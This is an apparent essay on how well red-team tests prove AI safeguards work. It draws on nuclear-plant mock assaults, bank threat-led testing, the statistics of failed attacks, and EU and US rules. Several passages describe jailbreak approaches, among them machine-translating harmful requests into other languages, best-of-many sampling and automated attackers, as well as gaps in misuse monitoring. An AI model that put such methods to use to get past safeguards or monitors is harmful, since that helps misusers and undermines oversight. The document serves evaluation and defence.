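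The guards know the date of the mock attack in advance. NRC (2013) cites safety and the need to organise two sets of guards, one to take part and one to protect the plant in the meantime. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) objected in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that 8 to 12 weeks' notice gives guards ample time to prepare. She added that some of the referees who decide who "dies" were volunteers from the plant with no security experience.

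An announced exercise can still reveal weaknesses. GAO staff watched one in which the plant's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". But if the guards win, the result is evidence only about how guards perform when they expect an attack.

### Guards who had seen the plan

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. It belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs its own mock assaults. Before an exercise there in June 2003, a computer simulation predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks. They won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

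The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards taking part had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. The investigators replied that a guard would have been able to tell which attack was beginning from certain events in the simulations, and they considered the results too tainted to rely on.

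The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target. Guards had also parked trucks in useful places beforehand, kept extra armed colleagues on standby, and disabled the sensors that register laser hits by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline. The inspector general found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees accused of involvement denied it. The evidence of a leak in 2003 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that cheating went on for twenty years.

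The manager noticed the problem only because someone had predicted a different result. AI developers rarely publish a prediction before a red team starts work. If they did, an unexpectedly good result would give them a reason to check whether the testers had enough time, access and skill, or whether the defence had been trained on the test.

### One company on both sides

At the commercial power plants, the argument was about who employed the attackers. Before 2001, a plant's own guards sometimes played the attackers. The NRC found that some mock attackers fought less well than a credible terrorist group would. It then wrote standards for their fitness, training and tactics, and asked the industry to provide a permanent team. The industry had worried that such a team would become skilled enough to exceed the design basis threat. In June 2004 the industry's lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy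 Institute, hired Wackenhut to supply the team. Wackenhut was a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants.

POGO called this a "blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman. Wackenhut's attackers might go easy on plants the company guarded, because a defeat there would embarrass it. An NRC official also wondered whether they might fight harder at plants guarded by competitors. The NRC replied that Wackenhut's knowledge of nuclear plants should make its team a more capable adversary. Both arguments have some force, since the company had the skill a good simulated attacker needs but also a financial reason to hold back at plants it guarded.

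The industry promised three precautions. The head of the attack team would report to Wackenhut's chief executive rather than to the head of the guard business, the team would include guards from other companies, and no member would attack the plant where they normally worked. About a third of the team did come from other companies.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) judged these steps reasonable. Investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that guards knew the plans. But they concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the two parts of Wackenhut, and that the NRC had no power to enforce the promises. One industry official admitted having to take the chief executive's word on who reported to whom. In March 2006, the manager responsible for keeping the attack team separate moved to another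 job at Wackenhut.

The investigators also found that the NRC's staff had omitted an alternative from the options they gave the commissioners. The Department of Energy had offered to supply attackers, probably from a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no commercial power plants. That subsidiary's guards had seen the simulations at Y-12. Accepting the offer would have removed the conflict of interest at the power plants, but it would not have guaranteed honest tests.

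AI developers face a milder version of this problem. They choose and pay most of their outside testers, who may want to be hired again. Some companies sell developers both training data and red teaming. Government testers such as UK AISI don't depend on a developer for their income, but they need its cooperation to test a model before release.

### Three protesters at Y-12

Three people, far weaker than any attacker in a mock assault, cut through three fences at Y-12 on July 28, 2012, and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Security Magazine's *Report Blames DOE for Compromised Security Test at Y-12* describes them as anti-nuclear protesters who defaced the building with spray paint and blood.

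The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that the alarms worked but the response failed. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another failed to notice the protesters when a movable camera showed them. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Guards heard the protesters hammering on the wall and took them for maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive did not notice them until they walked up to the patrol vehicle to surrender, and then let them take things out of their backpacks.

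A long list of unrepaired equipment contributed to these mistakes. The site sent guards to check places where cameras had failed, and a senior security official thought this practice and frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent. Separate contractors ran the equipment and employed the guards. Federal officials believed they could not order repairs while substitutes such as these checks were in place. They had also rated the site highly, using reports based on the contractors' own assessments. A review two months earlier had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarms.

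The break-in shows why a worst-case test needs a realistic defence as well as a strong simulated attacker. Guards who can defeat a trained assault team in an exercise should also be able to stop three protesters, but only if the guards and cameras on an ordinary night are as good as those in the exercise.

AI tests have had the same weakness. Anthropic's first bug bounty tested classifiers that were too strict to release, and the public bounty for Claude Fable 5 used a different model. Testers whose accounts are exempt from bans learn whether a classifier flags their attacks, but not whether anyone at the company would respond.

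### A leaked test, a month later

The Department of Energy sent inspectors to Y-12 in August 2012 to find out what was wrong. While riding in a patrol vehicle at night, one inspector noticed a copy of the written test that guards were due to take the next day. The test and its answers had already reached numerous captains, lieutenants and officers, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

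The inspectors had sent the test to the site's main contractor to check the questions for accuracy, because federal officials often lacked the detailed knowledge to do so. A manager there passed it to the guard company, where an officer circulated it as a study aid and warned colleagues by email not to leave the questions "lying around". Everyone involved denied intending to cheat. The DOE Office of Inspector General doubted their denials but had no direct evidence to contradict them. It noted that the leak was discovered by chance, and that a contractor official had handled test materials in the same way at another site.

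The inspectors lost control of the test because they needed help from the people they were testing. Outside evaluators of AI models often need similar help, since the developer knows most about how its safeguards work. A developer that learns the exact questions can train a model or classifier on them, intentionally or not. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some tests private, but they may then miss errors that the developer would have caught.

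### What AI developers could take from the nuclear system

Developers already write threat models, which serve some of the same purposes as a design basis threat. But each AI company decides which attackers to plan for and can change that decision. If a regulator defined these attackers for every company, outsiders could compare companies, and no company could choose an attacker its safeguards can already stop. GAO's findings suggest that companies would still try to influence the definition, so the regulator would need to publish its reasons for leaving a threat out.

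When an attack on a nuclear plant exceeds the design basis threat, the government is supposed to take over. AI developers have no real equivalent of this backup. If an attacker is too skilled for a developer's classifier, nobody else can stop the model from answering, although the police may catch the attacker later. Leaving strong attackers out of the threat model is therefore riskier for an AI developer than for a power plant.

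### Banks and intelligence on real groups

Banks, unlike nuclear plants, have a long record of serious attacks. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), a shared method for using this record in tests.

The bank and its supervisors begin a test by choosing the functions whose failure would matter most, such as payments. A specialist company then studies which groups are likely to attack that particular bank, what they want and how they work. It also looks for information those groups could find, such as details of staff or exposed systems. It uses this research to write several scenarios. In one, the red team might imitate a criminal group that sends employees malicious emails, gradually gains control of more computers, and tries to make fraudulent payments.

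The red team attacks the bank's live systems while a public authority supervises. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the staff who normally defend the network, unlike the guards at a nuclear plant, have no chance to prepare. Afterwards both sides go through the attack together to find out what the defenders missed. The bank then has to draw up a plan for fixing the weaknesses, but it isn't given a pass or fail grade.

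The method also openly makes up for the red team's lack of time. Under the EU's current rules, the active part of a test lasts at least 12 weeks, which is long for an AI test but short compared with the time a patient spy could take. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working password, so that it can test the defences further in. The testers record this help, so readers of the results can see which steps they managed alone. UK AISI's ban-exempt accounts gave similar help in its attack on Anthropic's classifiers. AI developers could list all such help in a standard form so that readers could more easily tell a forecast from a worst-case result.

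### DORA's rules for internal testers

TIBER-EU began as a voluntary framework. Since January 2025, an EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has required threat-led tests, normally at least every three years, at the financial institutions that authorities select. Testers must have a good reputation, proven expertise and insurance against misconduct and negligence.

DORA lets some institutions use their own staff as attackers, under conditions in Articles 26 and 27:

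- A public authority must approve the use of internal testers.
- The authority must verify that the institution has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest while designing and running the test.
- The provider of threat intelligence must come from outside the institution.
- The institution must hire external testers for every third test.

The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers.

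Internal testers know the bank's systems well, which can make them strong attackers, but they may share its assumptions about what an attacker would try. Under the rule on intelligence, an outside company chooses which groups to imitate, which makes it harder for the bank to pick an easy adversary. The periodic external test then lets the authority check the internal results. If outsiders repeatedly get in where staff failed, the internal team was too weak or too gentle.

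These are stronger protections than Wackenhut's promises, because they are law and an authority has to check them. They still don't prove that a red team performs like the group it imitates. Banks keep their results confidential, so outsiders can't compare what red teams achieved with what criminals later did. Scenarios built from intelligence will also resemble groups that are already known. The EU's rules partly address this by letting one scenario in a test depict a possible future threat.

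### What AI testing could borrow from banks

AI developers have begun to collect the necessary intelligence, and Anthropic and Google publish some of it. But the developer usually holds the most useful records, writes the threat model and picks the testers. DORA would not allow that arrangement for a bank's internal testers. A developer could instead let an outside company read its misuse records and write the scenarios, with protections for users' privacy.

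Developers could also copy the secrecy by giving a red team ordinary accounts without telling the staff who investigate misuse. The test would show how long an attacker can keep going before anyone closes the accounts. For a realistic start, the testers could model their access on the fraudulent accounts and stolen keys in Anthropic's reports. A few people would have to know about the test so that they could stop it before it harmed customers or led to a police report.

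This approach suits cybercrime much better than other dangers. A bank's red team can carry out nearly every step of a robbery and stop before taking the money, but biology testers can't safely do the same with a pathogen. Testers also have much less intelligence about biological attacks, and almost none about models that secretly plot against their developers.

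## How much a failed attack proves

When a red team fails to break a model's safeguards, either the safeguards are good or the red team missed something. Simple statistics can put an upper bound on how often testers of the same kind would succeed if they kept going, but not on what attackers with other methods would achieve, which many published safety claims depend on.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers attack a model for 1,000 hours and never succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare success may not have happened yet. If successes come independently at a steady rate of *r* an hour, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000*r*). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *r* where this chance falls to 5%, which here is about 0.003 an hour. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the amount of testing is called the rule of three.

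Real attackers may spend much more time than testers. If they spend 100,000 hours, a rate of 0.003 successes an hour would give them 300 successes. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 300 with 95% confidence. To lower that upper limit to one, the testers would need 300,000 hours without a successful attack.

The rule did reasonably well for Anthropic's first classifiers. Invited testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which implies a limit of about 2.4 in the 3,700 hours of the public contest. Contestants found one and a borderline second. The limit did not apply to UK AISI's automated attack, which used a completely different method.

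The hours also have to be independent, and a single tester's hours usually aren't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, basing each on the last reply, has made one attempt rather than 100. If the 1,000 hours came from 20 people who worked for 50 hours each, it is safer to count them as 20 failed campaigns. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is then 14% per campaign. This limit applies only to campaigns of about 50 hours, since someone who works for 500 hours may use the first 400 to learn how the defence behaves.

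Test prompts have a similar problem, because researchers often write many versions of the same request. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they carry roughly as much information as 150 unrelated prompts.

Developers don't always make clear what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes draw a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful.

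### How far a clean test should shift the odds

A developer also needs to know how much a null result should change its opinion of a model. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers to a share *p*ᵤ of prompts, with an acceptable one, whose share *p*ₛ is half as large. After *n* independent prompts without a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ.

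Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 leaves them almost unchanged.

AdvBench is a public list of 520 harmful requests. If an unsafe model would fail on 1% of them, a test with no failures gives a likelihood ratio of Λ = 0.07, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If an unsafe model would fail on only 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

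The table, based on Kaur's figures, shows how quickly the evidence weakens as harmful answers become rarer.

| Unsafe model's harm rate | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Clean result divides the odds by | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

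Kaur uses these figures partly to defend benchmarks, noting that at a 1% harm rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. A single harmful answer would also favour the acceptable model, because the unsafe model should have given about five and the acceptable one between two and three.

How far the odds that a model is unsafe need to fall depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the odds start even, the test has to divide them by 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 prompts in practice. Below a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean prompts can't halve the odds. Nobody knows whether models help with weapons of mass destruction that rarely, but if they do, developers need other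 evidence.

### Testers who would have failed anyway

The same formula applies to red teams. Kaur replaces the harm rates with *q*₁, the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the two are equal, Λ is 1 no matter how many campaigns the developer runs.

A failure by AgentDojo's standard attack is almost uninformative, because the attack never beat GPT-5 Mini even without a defence. A very aggressive test can also be uninformative if its graders count successes against acceptable models too. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. If a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns divide those odds by less than eight.

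A developer can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, which means giving the testers a system with a known weakness and recording how often they find it. Kaur writes that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report the result. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its automated attacker on Opus 4.8 as well as Fable 5. The attacker often succeeded on the older model, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain its low score on Fable 5.

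How much a failed attack proves also depends on the starting odds. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, UK AISI had tested 22 models and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks. Suppose someone therefore starts with odds of 20 to 1 that a new model has a serious hole. If a red team that finds 90% of such holes finds nothing, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which is still a 67% chance of a hole. If the red team finds only 10% of such holes, the odds fall only to 18 to 1.

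### Methods that nobody tried

All these calculations assume that real attackers use the same methods as the testers. Suppose instead that real attackers spend 2% of their 100,000 hours on a method no tester tried, and that this method succeeds once every 50 hours on average. Those 2,000 hours would produce about 40 successes. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps adding hours of the original kind of testing and never sees a success.

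| Hours of clean testing | Upper limit on successes by tested methods | Expected successes by the untried method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 294 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 40 |

After 100,000 hours, a developer who applied the rule of three to all attackers would report a limit of three successes, which would be wrong by a factor of more than ten. The extra 99,000 hours would not have helped find the new method, whereas 150 hours spent on that method would have given a 95% chance of at least one success.

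More hours help if the testers are representative. If they too spent 2% of their time on the new method, 1,000 hours of testing would have a 33% chance of revealing it, and 10,000 hours a 98% chance. A worst-case team can divide its time differently, as long as it tries the method.

Kaur makes the general point that a clean test places no upper limit on harm in real use unless some assumption connects the test prompts to that use. Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and a test of safeguards isn't supposed to resemble ordinary use. Kaur thinks a large public collection of real attack prompts would be more useful than longer benchmarks. The logs that Cisco Talos recovered are a small step towards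 such a collection, though they are biased towards careless attackers.

### The threat-model coverage gap

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls one version of this problem the "threat-model coverage gap", meaning the difference between the population a threat model describes and the population that actually uses the system. Automated attackers often beat people at searching a fixed list of harms, but a more thorough search won't reveal harms that are missing from the list.

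Gaikwad tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with 75 harmful requests from HarmBench. In English, the model gave no unsafe answers. When the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. The English result implies an upper limit of about 4% on the rate of unsafe answers in English, but every other language had a higher rate, from 6.7% to 10.7%.

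Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which is fair. Another small model judged the answers, and no native speakers checked them. The 375 attempts also reuse 75 requests, so they are not fully independent. The reported significance test (*p* = 0.0013) therefore probably overstates how certain the result is.

Older fields have made similar mistakes. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from implementation errors, deployment mistakes and abuse of human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, a gap that more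 tests on the original group would not have revealed.

Gaikwad concludes that developers need evaluators from other countries and backgrounds, because familiarity with a place helps people notice which harms are missing. The experiment only partly supports this, because once somebody had thought of trying other languages, software did the translation, the attack and the grading in about two hours on one laptop. Outsiders may therefore be most useful for suggesting what to search, and a program can then do much of the searching.

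Developers could instead wait for incidents after release and fix the problems they find. Gaikwad accepts that this has probably helped, since a related attack by researchers in 2023 succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time. But incident databases rely mainly on English-language news, so developers may never learn of harm to people who can't easily report it.

### When two success rates are comparable

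Developers also use test results to claim that a new model is safer than an old one. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), such comparisons require that the two attack success rates measure the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately.

One study they examine broke the first condition. It reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG, the gradient attack. But it drew 392 answers to each request for its own method and selected the most promising one, while it drew only one answer for GCG. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of at least one success, so the extra attempts alone could explain the gap.

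Chouldechova and colleagues then gave an older Llama 2 model harmful requests with no jailbreak, repeating each request 50 times. With the model set to give more random answers, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though that study used a different judge.

Inaccurate judging can violate the second condition. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

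The requests can also be poorly chosen. One "harmful" set included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the set's category for banned political activity clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

Null results need the same care. If a judge recognises only 60% of successful attacks, 1,000 hours with no recorded success put the upper limit on the true success rate at 0.005 an hour instead of 0.003. A stricter definition of a universal jailbreak can also turn a success into a null result without any change to the model. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because one real failure is informative even if no one estimates how often failures occur.

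### Grading the wording of safety claims

Describing what testers did requires much less support than drawing conclusions about other attackers or about risk. The table grades wordings like those in system cards.

| Claim | What a null result contributes |
|---|---|
| These testers found no universal jailbreak | Full support, if the developer defines success and the graders are reliable |
| Testers like these would rarely find one | Good support, if there were enough independent attempts and the developer gives the upper limit |
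| The new safeguards are stronger than the old ones | Support only if similar testers attacked both under the same rules |
| The safeguards are robust to jailbreaks | Partial support, if the testers were at least as strong as real attackers and tried their methods |
| Misuse is unlikely | Little support without estimates of how many people will try, what else they could use and whether anyone would stop them |

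Readers can easily mistake a claim at the top of this table for one at the bottom. For example, "No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" accurately describes a test, but people may take it to mean that criminals won't find one.

A report of a failed attack would be more useful if it gave the number of testers, the hours each worked, their access, the methods they tried and how often the testers broke a system with a known weakness. It should also name any important methods they didn't try. Developers already have most of this information, but when Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers, only one result came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

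### What laws and official guidance require

The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to requiring fidelity. Developers who sign it agree to match the skill of relevant misusers at drawing out a model's abilities. They also agree to make evaluations externally valid, which means the results should be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can help to show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.

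The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that people get round, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources the testers had, and under what foreseeable conditions the argument for release would no longer hold. The published version can be a summary, so outsiders may not see these details.

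Outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. A developer can go without them if it searches early, can't find qualified ones, and accounts for the added uncertainty. It can also skip them for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already judged acceptable. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

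In its principles, UK AISI recommends that developers name the attackers their safeguards should stop and state their assumptions. It recommends that they then collect several kinds of evidence, have third parties gather or assess some of it, and repeat the assessment regularly after release. The institute's summary of these principles sets no minimum skill level or number of hours for the testers.

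American state laws focus on disclosure. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement, which New York shares, as a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an order to hire auditors. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could comply with the California law while promising to do almost nothing.

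Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A draft federal bill would have the government license organisations to carry out such audits (DLA Piper, 2026).

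The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows the law and its own published framework. If the framework promises 500 hours of red teaming, an auditor could confirm that the hours were completed even if the testers were much weaker than real attackers. Neither the California nor the Illinois law sets a standard for how realistic testers must be, while the EU's rules for banks at least require outside intelligence about likely attackers.

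Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer who claimed that misuse was unlikely based only on a null result might break this rule. But both laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so ordinary overconfidence may be legal.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the red team

*Monitoring* can limit the harm from methods that testers missed, as long as it doesn't rely on recognising those methods. In the earlier example, the untried method succeeded 40 times. If investigators independently noticed 80% of the attackers from their accounts or later behaviour and stopped them before they did harm, eight successful attackers would remain. Testers would need to measure that 80% separately, using attackers who try to avoid notice. If the new method also hides the attacker from the monitor, both safeguards will fail.

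*Fast response* helps when serious harm would require many successes. If the 100,000 hours of attack were spread over 100 days, the untried method would succeed about once every two and a half days. If the developer discovered the first success immediately and blocked the method a week later, the expected number of successes would be about four instead of 40. UK AISI lists "maintenance safeguards", which keep other protections effective over time, as a separate part of a developer's plan. A developer can rehearse them before release.

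Outside testers add most when their methods differ from the in-house team's. Comparing what two teams find can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. If one team finds ten weaknesses, another finds eight, and four are the same, a standard method from wildlife surveys gives an estimate of 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 in total. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain. The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Both teams are likely to miss the most obscure weaknesses, so six is probably too low.

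Events after release provide the best check on the simulated attackers, at least for jailbreaks common enough to count. Before each release, a developer could publish a 95% upper limit on the number of serious jailbreaks it expects in the first three months, then have outsiders count them. Over 20 releases, about one count should exceed its limit. If six did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the developer would know that its testers were too weak or that it had underestimated how much effort real attackers would make. It could then widen the safety margin for the next release.
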